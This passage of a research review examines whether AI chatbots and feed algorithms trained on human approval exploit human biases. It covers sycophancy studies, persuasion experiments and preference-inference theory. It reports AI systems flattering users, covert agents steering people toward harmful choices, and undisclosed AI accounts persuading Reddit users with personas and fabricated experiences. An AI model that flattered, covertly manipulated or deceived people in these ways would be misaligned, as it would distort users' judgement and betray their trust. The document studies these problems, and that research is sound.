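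Even if the thumbs data were the main cause, users' lack of information could have contributed. A user who hears that a business plan is brilliant may not know that the chatbot praises most business plans. An experiment could tell half the users how often the chatbot gives such praise before they rate it. If their ratings fell to the level that a more candid version receives, the high ratings came mainly from not knowing this. If their ratings stayed high, a preference for praise would be the more likely explanation, though some users may enjoy praise without believing it.

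### How strongly raters prefer agreement

If approval training makes chatbots sycophantic, the preference data should show people favoring agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta looked for this pattern in three public datasets of human comparisons (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful response. Chatbot Arena contains votes from ordinary users, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. The researchers had a language model rate how far each response agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation.

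| Collection | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Agreement is often the right response, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also sorted the comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable response won more often than it lost in all three collections, by 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 percentage points. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, it won more often by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but lost more often by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

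Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. That seems right, but even a weak preference can matter. Leaving out ties, people chose the more agreeable response about 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and optimization can turn a 55 percent preference into a much stronger one, as the earlier calculation showed. A reward model might also learn to reward agreement with valid claims and then reward agreement with invalid ones. But people may have chosen the agreeable responses for other reasons, such as clarity, and the researchers did not train any chatbots on these data to find out.

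Researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge in place of human raters. Another language model wrote the judge's scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It was not asked to reward sycophancy, but its rule for social harmony favored avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Across 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to increase sycophancy, training with rules that emphasized the value produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9 percent of responses, compared with 36.9 percent for rules that emphasized its opposite. Randomly selected values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. A company can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic even if no human rater prefers sycophancy.

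### When sycophancy enters training

Another way to test the influence of ratings is to measure a model before and after it learns from preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues did this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) for three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to produce preferred responses.

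In nine comparisons (three tests on each of three models), preference training increased sycophancy in four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, reduced it in four and left it unchanged in one. The models were already about as sycophantic after being trained to imitate example answers as they were at the end of training. In OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came during a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

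Sycophancy that a model learns by imitation does not meet the definition of exploitation. But as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, larger chatbots that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers. Human approval could therefore have shaped the small models indirectly. And where AI judges labeled the preference data, a small effect from preference training is weak evidence about human raters.

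The result also depends on how one measures sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that the usual measure, how often a model changes a correct answer, mixes the influence of the user's claim with how firmly the model held its answer. They measure firmness as the lead of the model's own answer $\hat{a}$ over the wrong answer $x$ that the user will suggest:

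$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat{a}) - \log p_0(x)$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability the model gives each answer before it sees the suggestion. They then calculate the same gap with the suggestion $s$ in the prompt. The push is the part of the lead that the suggestion removed:

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}(s)$$

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. If a suggestion has a push of 2 on two models, the one with a lead of 3 keeps its answer and the one with a lead of 1.5 switches. Counting changed answers would make only the second model look sycophantic, although the suggestion moved both equally.

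Yao and colleagues applied these measures to 13 model versions from five families and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Even before any training on example answers or preferences, models deferred to a claim in the prompt and gave a professor's claim more weight than one from an unreliable source. They plausibly picked up this habit from human writing, and it is often sensible.

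When the user doubted a correct answer without giving a reason or an alternative, models that had only learned to predict text mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training gave in more often, even when it had held its answer just as firmly. If the user named another answer, most of these versions abandoned firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than weighing evidence.

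The timing fits the idea that models learn to give in because people reward it, but doesn't establish that this is the cause. Some of the versions that gave in more often had been trained to imitate example answers but had never undergone preference training. Yang and colleagues also found that models trained only to predict text abandoned correct answers under pressure in 59 to 78 percent of cases. Their test used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, with reasons and citations, which may explain the difference.

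A more direct experiment would train two copies of a model on human comparisons, one on the original data and one on data where unwarranted agreement has no advantage. If the first copy were more sycophantic, that would be evidence that human preferences caused the difference.

### What affirming answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how sycophancy affects people. The researchers first compared 11 chatbots with human advisers and found that the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The chatbots sided with the poster in 51 percent of the cases where the forum had judged the poster to be wrong.

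The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's responses higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. In another experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI did not protect them from its influence.

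A company that trained a chatbot on these reactions would reward it for sycophancy. Missing facts are a less likely explanation here than in the reading experiment, because people knew the history of their own conflicts. They may still have lacked the other person's perspective, which the endorsing responses were less likely to mention. Cheng and colleagues did not ask people to reconsider their ratings after hearing that perspective, so the experiments don't directly show that the higher ratings differed from what people would have given after careful thought.

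The comparison with a disapproving chatbot also doesn't show what people would have done without any advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, either talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then decided. The chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, offering 63 percent more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it.

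Even so, its advice brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3 percent expected the advice to drive people apart.

The likely reason is that slanted advice still contains useful information. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot made people more accurate, and opinions converged more when it stated more facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect a chatbot to take their side discount what it tells them.

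A version instructed to be more sycophantic weakened the convergence, but it did not push people further apart than no chat did. People also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. The two studies are compatible if people like some affirmation but not too much. Training on approval would then push a chatbot toward the amount people like best, which could still be more than is good for their judgment.

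Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other released models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the experiment, and sycophancy showed no upward trend over time.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 commercial and open models on user claims that called for correction or caution. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent across models. Adding a short profile of the user raised this rate by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because the users and their messages were synthetic, these figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. They do suggest that developers can largely prevent this kind of agreement, even though training on human feedback is standard across the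 industry.

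## Influence through bias, through information and through considered preference

When a model changes what people choose or believe, it may have exploited a bias, but it may also have given them useful information or served a preference they already had. For example, the chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested sided with people and still made them more accurate.

These explanations lead to different predictions. Influence through information should weaken if people learn that the information was false or one-sided. If a model serves a considered preference, people should make the same choice when given more time to think, and should say they wanted the result. Influence through a bias will often fade when people slow down or learn what is affecting them. Researchers have tried all of these tests on feeds or chatbots, but each can give misleading results.

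### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has nearly emptied. Like the owner of the smart pantry, the guest may wish the chips were out of reach, but a guest who had finished a bowl of salad might be glad to have more.

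Kleinberg and colleagues apply the idea to someone scrolling through a feed, whom they model as two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead, and they treat its preferences as the person's real ones. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability $p$, which they call moreishness. If it does, the person keeps scrolling regardless of what the reflective self prefers. Otherwise, the reflective self decides. It stays interested after each item with probability $q$, and while it is interested, an item is worth $\bar v$ to it on average. Viewing each item also means giving up $W$, the value of what the person could be doing instead.

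A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self loses interest, which takes $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net value of $\bar v - W$. The second lasts for as long as the impulsive self keeps wanting more. It averages $p/(1-p)$ items, and each one costs $W$ and gives the reflective self nothing. The expected number of items $T$ and the expected net value $S$ are

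$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the feed at all. The platform can measure the length of a session but not its value. With $W$ set to 1, three different changes to a feed all lengthen sessions from five items to six:

| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | $\bar v$ | Items per session | Net value |
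|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish and more valuable | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.9 | 6 | 3.5 |

Suppose the platform sees the longer sessions and keeps making the feed more moreish without improving it. Sessions grow to 7.5 items, at which point a visit is worth nothing to the user, and any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, sessions are longest at the point where the user gains nothing. They suggest that this is why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

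Moreishness isn't always bad, as the last row of the table shows. If $\bar v$ rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in $p$, the user is best off at six items per session. But sessions keep lengthening to almost 11 items, where the net value falls back to zero. A platform that maximizes session length would go well past six items even if it only wanted to make users happy, because it would treat time spent as proof of enjoyment.

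The model assumes that the reflective self correctly predicts what a visit will be worth. Someone who underestimates how long they will stay could keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off, so return visits don't show that users benefit. The model also stipulates that the reflective self is the one that counts. To apply the model to real people, researchers need some way to find out what that self wants.

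### Algorithms trained on rushed and unrushed choices

One way is to give people more time. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked 981 people to choose four movies from a list, each recommended by a stranger. The rushed group had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time and a countdown in milliseconds. The unrushed group had 15 minutes, an assurance that this was plenty and a clock that counted in minutes. The researchers picked recommenders' names that suggested a race and gender, and attached them at random.

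Rushed people were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unrushed people. The rate for other recommenders was about 18 percent. People might have treated a name as information, since tastes in movies do differ by race and gender. Agan and colleagues answer that such a sensible inference should also have affected unrushed people. That is a good argument about the difference between rushed and unrushed people, but it doesn't address the preference that remained among the unrushed, which was only marginally significant.

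The researchers then trained one recommendation algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank movies for the same people, whose choices were in neither training set. The algorithm trained on rushed choices put movies recommended by a person's own group 2.7 places higher than the others, while the one trained on unrushed choices put them about one place higher.

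A second experiment, with 753 white men, makes the result harder to interpret. The men favored their own group by 0.5 points when rushed and 0.8 points when unrushed, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Yet the algorithms trained on their choices favored the men's own group by 3.3 places for rushed choices and 1.9 for unrushed ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages away much of the noise in individual choices, and that a ranking can turn a tiny difference in predicted clicks into several places. This explains how an algorithm can look more biased than the people it learned from, but not why the algorithm trained on rushed choices was the more biased of the two, since the men favored their own group no more when rushed than when unrushed.

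The same team carried out the Facebook audit that Kleinberg et al. describe. In the United States, 662 users rated how much they wanted to see the posts at the top of their feeds. Posts by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher than posts by other friends that the user had rated equally. Among 200 users in India, the gap between friends of the same religion and other friends was 1.11 places. For friend suggestions in the United States, the researchers ruled out a gap larger than 0.19 places.

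For 104 of the Americans, the researchers also recorded which posts they had recently liked or commented on. Friends of the user's own race had written 44.7 percent of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5 percent of the first ten posts in the feed and 59.9 percent of the last ten posts users had reacted to. The feed's percentage falls between the other two, as it would if the feed had learned from users' reactions. But users can only react to posts they see, so the feed probably caused part of the imbalance in their reactions.

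Agan and colleagues propose a correction that needs no list of biases. A platform would survey a small sample of users about what they want to see, learn which kinds of posts get more clicks than the survey answers justify, and adjust everyone's rankings accordingly. If it had too few survey responses, it could compare a quick behavior, such as pausing on a post, with a more deliberate one, such as sharing it after reading to the end. The correction works only if slower behavior is closer to what people want. Kleinberg and colleagues apply similar reasoning to medicine, where an algorithm may learn to predict a radiologist's in-the-moment diagnosis when its makers want the radiologist's reflective judgment.

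### What users do and what they say they want

Surveys can also test whether a feed gives people what they would have chosen for themselves. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

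The chronological tweets show what users get from their own decisions about whom to follow. If the ranked tweets are angrier, those decisions can't fully explain the anger. But users might prefer the angriest tweets from the accounts they follow and have no way to ask for them, so Milli and colleagues also needed the survey.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Users valued the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but valued the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. The ranking may therefore have served users' preferences a little overall, but its choice of political tweets went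 against what they said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People therefore ask for some of the content that makes a feed divisive, so a divisive feed isn't in itself evidence that a model has exploited a bias.

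This result contrasts with the one from Facebook, where ranking by users' stated wishes would have shown them more posts from other groups. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favor their political side deliberately, whereas favoritism by race or religion may be more automatic. They also point out that they had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. Users might welcome civil tweets from the other side if the pool contained any. A quick answer about one tweet among twenty may also reflect a first impression more than considered judgment.

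More deliberate behavior isn't always a better guide to what people want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used a language model to label the basic values, such as caring or tradition, that posts expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X. Posts from followed accounts matched the values users said they held (average correlation 0.30). Among those posts, X's ranking promoted values that ran slightly against users' own (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication Republicans showed a very slight match.

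Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well. Replies matched them much less, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the ranking then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this causally, and they had little data on individual behavior, only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Only about 7 percent of those interactions were replies.

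If they are right, the ranking gives too much weight to considered responses rather than exploiting a bias. Writing a reply takes more thought than tapping a like button, and someone can decide on reflection to answer a post without wanting more like it. Giving users more time wouldn't help, but giving replies less weight might.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Persuasive chatbots raise the question of influence through information more directly, because they make arguments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. People rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The experiments covered 707 political issues and included control groups that had no persuasive conversation.

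In the average condition, the conversation moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. About 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The researchers varied many features of the chatbots to find out which ones mattered:

| Change to the chatbot | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalizing its arguments | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
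| Telling it to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Using a reward model to pick its replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Replacing an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with a March 2025 version | 3.50 |

Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. These were moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories.

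The successful changes all increased the number of factual claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions.

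The reward model is the part of the study most relevant to exploitation, because it learned from people's reactions in 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. With open models, this selection added about one claim per conversation, although nobody had programmed the reward model to favor claims. The selection also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

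Other changes reduced accuracy more. In fact-checking, 81 percent of all claims were rated accurate, but telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced the accurate share of its claims from 78 to 62 percent. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move people 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, about 30 percent of them inaccurate. In the average condition, chatbots made 5.6 claims per conversation, and 16 percent were inaccurate.

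Some of the persuasion by information was surely legitimate, because a person who hears a good argument for the first time has a reason to change their mind. But listeners may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, much as raters may take length as a sign of quality. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so hardly anyone could have checked 25 claims. Listeners were in much the same position as the readers who had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage.

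Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims accounted for the persuasion. A model told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than the same model given the ordinary instruction to provide information. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little for a strong test. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims also had no additional persuasive effect after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. This suggests that false claims persuade about as well as true ones, as one would expect if listeners respond to quantity and can't tell which claims are true.

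An experiment could separate these explanations by holding the number of claims constant and varying how many are true and relevant. Participants would then learn which claims were false and what the other side would have said in reply, and could revise their opinions. Any change of opinion that remained would more plausibly reflect considered judgment. Any change that disappeared could have come from missing information, a bias toward long lists of claims, or both.

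Personalization had a small effect on average, but it could still have a large effect on a few people. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found no clear average advantage for messages tailored to individuals over a generic one. A shift of about 21 points in one person in 50, and none in anybody else, would produce the same average of 0.43. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to treat a minority of that size differently from everyone else.

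### Whether a tactic did the persuading

Political questions have no agreed right answer, so it is hard to tell whether persuasion left people worse off. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a randomized trial that avoided this problem by using decisions with better and worse options. The 233 participants discussed hypothetical financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent that was either neutral or instructed to steer them covertly toward a hidden goal. Those who talked to the manipulative agents were significantly more likely to move toward harmful options and away from the best one.

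The result shows that agents with covert instructions can mislead people, at least when the decision has no real consequences. The agents may not have exploited a bias, though, since hiding the fees on an investment can mislead even a careful person.

Another approach is to look for manipulative tactics in what a chatbot wrote. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The system predicted users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. It generated 16 candidate replies to each post, used a language model to compare them, and published the winner. After an outcry, Reddit banned the accounts and let the forum's moderators release the comments.

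In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to search the 1,532 comments for signs of eight cognitive biases. About 44 percent reflected the availability heuristic, using a vivid example as evidence of how common something is. About 40 percent judged how likely something was by how well it fitted a stereotype or a story, and 20 percent generalized from a handful of cases. Jaidka and Ahmed describe confirmation bias as especially prevalent, but it ranked fifth, at 24 percent. Two human annotators agreed with the model's labels about 95 percent of the time, though on the same examples that the researchers had used to refine its instructions.

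These labels describe the reasoning in the comments, but a reader may notice that an anecdote proves little. To show that a tactic persuaded people, researchers would at least have to find it more often in comments that changed someone's mind than in comments that didn't. Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed only the text. Users on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view, and each account reportedly received 6 to 12. The 33 accounts therefore received at most 396 deltas, so roughly three quarters or more of the comments earned none. A tactic that appears in 40 percent of all comments may well have failed in most of them.

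Even a higher success rate wouldn't show which tactic worked, because a single comment can combine several. Nearly 75 percent of the comments cited outside sources, and 65 percent appealed to personal experience, which an AI account doesn't have. A comment might succeed because its story was vivid, because the story appeared to come from a witness, or because it cited a study. A chatbot can also follow a recognized persuasion technique and persuade less, as happened with moral reframing and deep canvassing in the British experiments.

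A language model chose each reply from the 16 candidates, so some tactics could have become common because the model tended to choose them. One of the three versions of the system was also trained on past comments that had earned deltas, so human reactions influenced its training. But the released data don't show which version wrote which comment. A direct test would take comments that contain a tactic, rewrite them without it while keeping the other arguments, and show the originals and the rewrites to randomly chosen readers.

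### Warning people about the influence

Considered judgment includes knowing how one is being influenced, so one test is to tell people and see whether the influence shrinks. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested this with 3,208 Americans. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Each participant then talked about politics with a chatbot instructed to shift their views.

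The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48 percent. In the second experiment, some people also learned which position the chatbot would argue for, and this made no detectable difference. The true reduction in persuasion may have been larger. The chatbot usually argued against a person's starting position, and people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. This tendency probably caused some of the measured change, and a warning wouldn't affect it.

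Other kinds of disclosure have much less effect. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, political messages written by AI moved readers' views by 9.7 points on average, and a label naming AI as the author did not significantly change this, although 95 percent of the people who saw the label believed it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a chatbot that argued against it using facts. The chatbot reduced their confidence in the belief about equally whether the researchers presented the chatbot as an AI tool or as a human expert.

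Together, the experiments suggest that people care more about a speaker's motives than about whether the speaker is a machine. This is reasonable, because knowing that an argument came from an AI reveals little about whether it is sound, but knowing that the speaker was told to argue one side gives people good reason to suspect that something was left out. People who discount a one-sided case may be correcting for selected evidence. The half of the influence that the warning removed could therefore have depended on people not knowing about the chatbot's instructions, with no bias involved.

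Warnings also weaken legitimate influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When people first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the other political party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians, agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34 percent gave it up completely without the warning, compared with 22 percent who saw it.

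People who read this warning wrote more and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think it stirred their party loyalties and led them to look for objections. If so, the warning may itself have introduced a bias, and people's judgment was arguably more considered without it. The warning also reduced their trust in AI chatbots generally, whereas the warning about persuasion had no significant effect.

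The test can fail in the other direction too, because knowing about a bias doesn't always remove it. The Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, remains after people measure the lines. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, people who knew that their flattering advice came from an AI were still influenced by it. Influence that continues after a warning may therefore come from good arguments or from a bias that people can't correct.

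A more informative experiment would vary the quality of the arguments as well as the warning. Some people would hear accurate and relevant arguments, others would hear the same number of weak or misleading ones, and half of each group would receive a warning. The warning would be helping people judge better if it mainly reduced the effect of the weak arguments, but only making them more suspicious if it reduced the effect of both kinds equally. Orchinik and Rand call for research on this difference, since their own chatbots argued about contested issues with reasonable arguments on both sides.

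## Why observed choices alone cannot reveal a bias

The tests on feeds and chatbots all change something, such as how much time people have or what they know about the chatbot, and then compare the resulting choices. Platforms also hold vast records of choices people made under ordinary conditions, but those records alone cannot show which choices came from a bias.

Observed choices alone generally can't reveal a bias. A claim of exploitation depends on what people would have chosen without the bias, and the records contain only what they did choose. This is a problem of identifiability. More data makes a noisy estimate more precise, but no amount of data can distinguish between two explanations that predict exactly the same data.

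### One behavior, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behavior into two parts. A reward function $R$ gives a number to every action in every situation, according to how much the person wants it. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into behavior, and it contains all of the person's reasoning, habits and biases. The behavior $\pi$ is what the person does in each situation, so

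$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer sees $\pi$ and wants to know $R$. To set aside the problem of limited data, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows $\pi$ completely. Even then, every possible reward function fits the behavior if one pairs it with a suitable planner. Suppose someone scrolls through a feed until two every morning. Three simple pairs fit this habit and everything else the person does:

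| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Fully anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: behaves the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

Depending on the pair, the person never makes a mistake, always makes the worst possible choice, or wants nothing. Nobody would believe any of these descriptions, but each predicts the person's behavior perfectly.

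Reversing the signs of both the true planner and the true reward function gives another pair that fits the observed choices. If the person really enjoys most of what they do but sometimes loses track of time, the reversed pair describes someone who hates most of what they do and gets what they want only when they lose track of time.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length $K$ of the shortest computer program that generates something. A program that generates a planner and a reward function can also generate the behavior, by applying one to the other. A few more lines of code then turn the behavior into any of the three pairs in the table. If those lines have length $c$, and $(p',R')$ is one of the three pairs, then for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits the behavior,

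$$K(p',R') \le K(p,R) + c$$

No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the unbelievable ones. Reversing both signs also takes only a short piece of code, so the true pair and its reverse are about equally simple. Which one is slightly shorter may depend on the programming language, so the difference in length is no basis for deciding whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

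Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complicated than the three in the table, because it would have to include details such as how much stronger anchoring is for chocolate than for wine. This is less convincing than the rest of their argument, because human behavior is complicated too, and a long explanation could still be the shortest way to generate it. The problem of reversed signs remains whether or not the conjecture is true.

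### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behavior. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as roughly sensible. The standard of considered judgment is also a normative assumption, because in the mathematics a slow, well-informed choice is just more behavior, and someone has to decide that it counts for more than a hasty one.

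An assumption about a bias can even make behavior more informative. *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences*, an economics chapter, gives the example of a person who has just seen six heads in a row and is offered a prize on the next flip. The person chooses blueberries if it lands tails and huckleberries if it lands heads. After six tails, they choose the opposite. With a fair coin, both arrangements give the same chance of each berry. But if the person commits the gambler's fallacy, believing that a run is due to end, the choices show that they prefer blueberries. If they simply like betting on a change, the choices are no evidence of which berry they prefer.

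*Human irrationality* (2021) makes the same point about machines that infer what people want. A machine can learn more from someone's behavior if it has a correct model of their irrationality. If it wrongly assumes that they are rational, its conclusion can be worse than its initial guess.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few modest assumptions help. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around a grid with seven rewarded or penalized squares. Some demonstrators were short-sighted or overconfident, for example, and some also chose partly at random. The researchers then used a neural network to try to infer the rewards from the demonstrators' behavior. They measured the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by relying on the network's estimates.

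| What the method assumed | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Demonstrators are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Demonstrators are rational apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| The rewards are known for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Demonstrators are close to rational, in a way the network can learn | 86.4% |
| Neither known rewards nor near-rationality | 2.6% |

The methods that learned how demonstrators plan also assumed that each demonstrator plans the same way on similar tasks. The last row shows that this assumption isn't enough by itself. But the method in that row was better at predicting what demonstrators would do next. For a perfectly rational demonstrator, it predicted 72 percent of actions in new grids, compared with 64 percent for the method that assumed near-rationality.

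A model can therefore become better at predicting people while learning almost nothing about what they want. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that even if we had a complete table of what a person would do in every situation, we could not tell from the table alone which actions were mistakes. A perfectly accurate model of the person would repeat the mistakes too. Christiano allows that simple assumptions about human error have worked in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city.

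The assumption that people are close to rational is especially risky in cases of exploitation, because it may be true for most of a person's day but false when they use a feed trained on their responses. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative ads and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. By their definition, a system overrides a person's preferences when it puts the person in a situation where their behavior serves those preferences badly. But the purchases could mean either that the ads led people away from what they want or that people want different things when they see ads. Choosing between these explanations again requires an assumption about the reward.

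*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together by assigning probabilities to different combinations of them. A few observed actions often fit several combinations, and the method then reports all of those instead of picking one.

### A biased user who acts like an unbiased one

Armstrong and Mindermann put no limit on how strange a planner can be. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains even for people who reason normally. The users in its model reason correctly from what they perceive, but sometimes misperceive what happened.

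Suppose a user keeps choosing between two kinds of tutorial video, and a video succeeds if it teaches the user something. Each kind succeeds at a fixed rate that the user doesn't know. The user chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard learning rule. Before each choice, they draw a success rate for each kind at random from their current beliefs and pick the kind with the higher draw. After watching the video, they update their beliefs using Bayes' rule. The observer, such as the platform's recommender, has a record of which videos the user picks but not of whether those videos succeed.

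An unbiased user perceives every outcome correctly. A biased user perceives a success as a success with probability $u$, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability $v$. If a kind of video really succeeds at rate $\mu$, the biased user perceives successes at the rate

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

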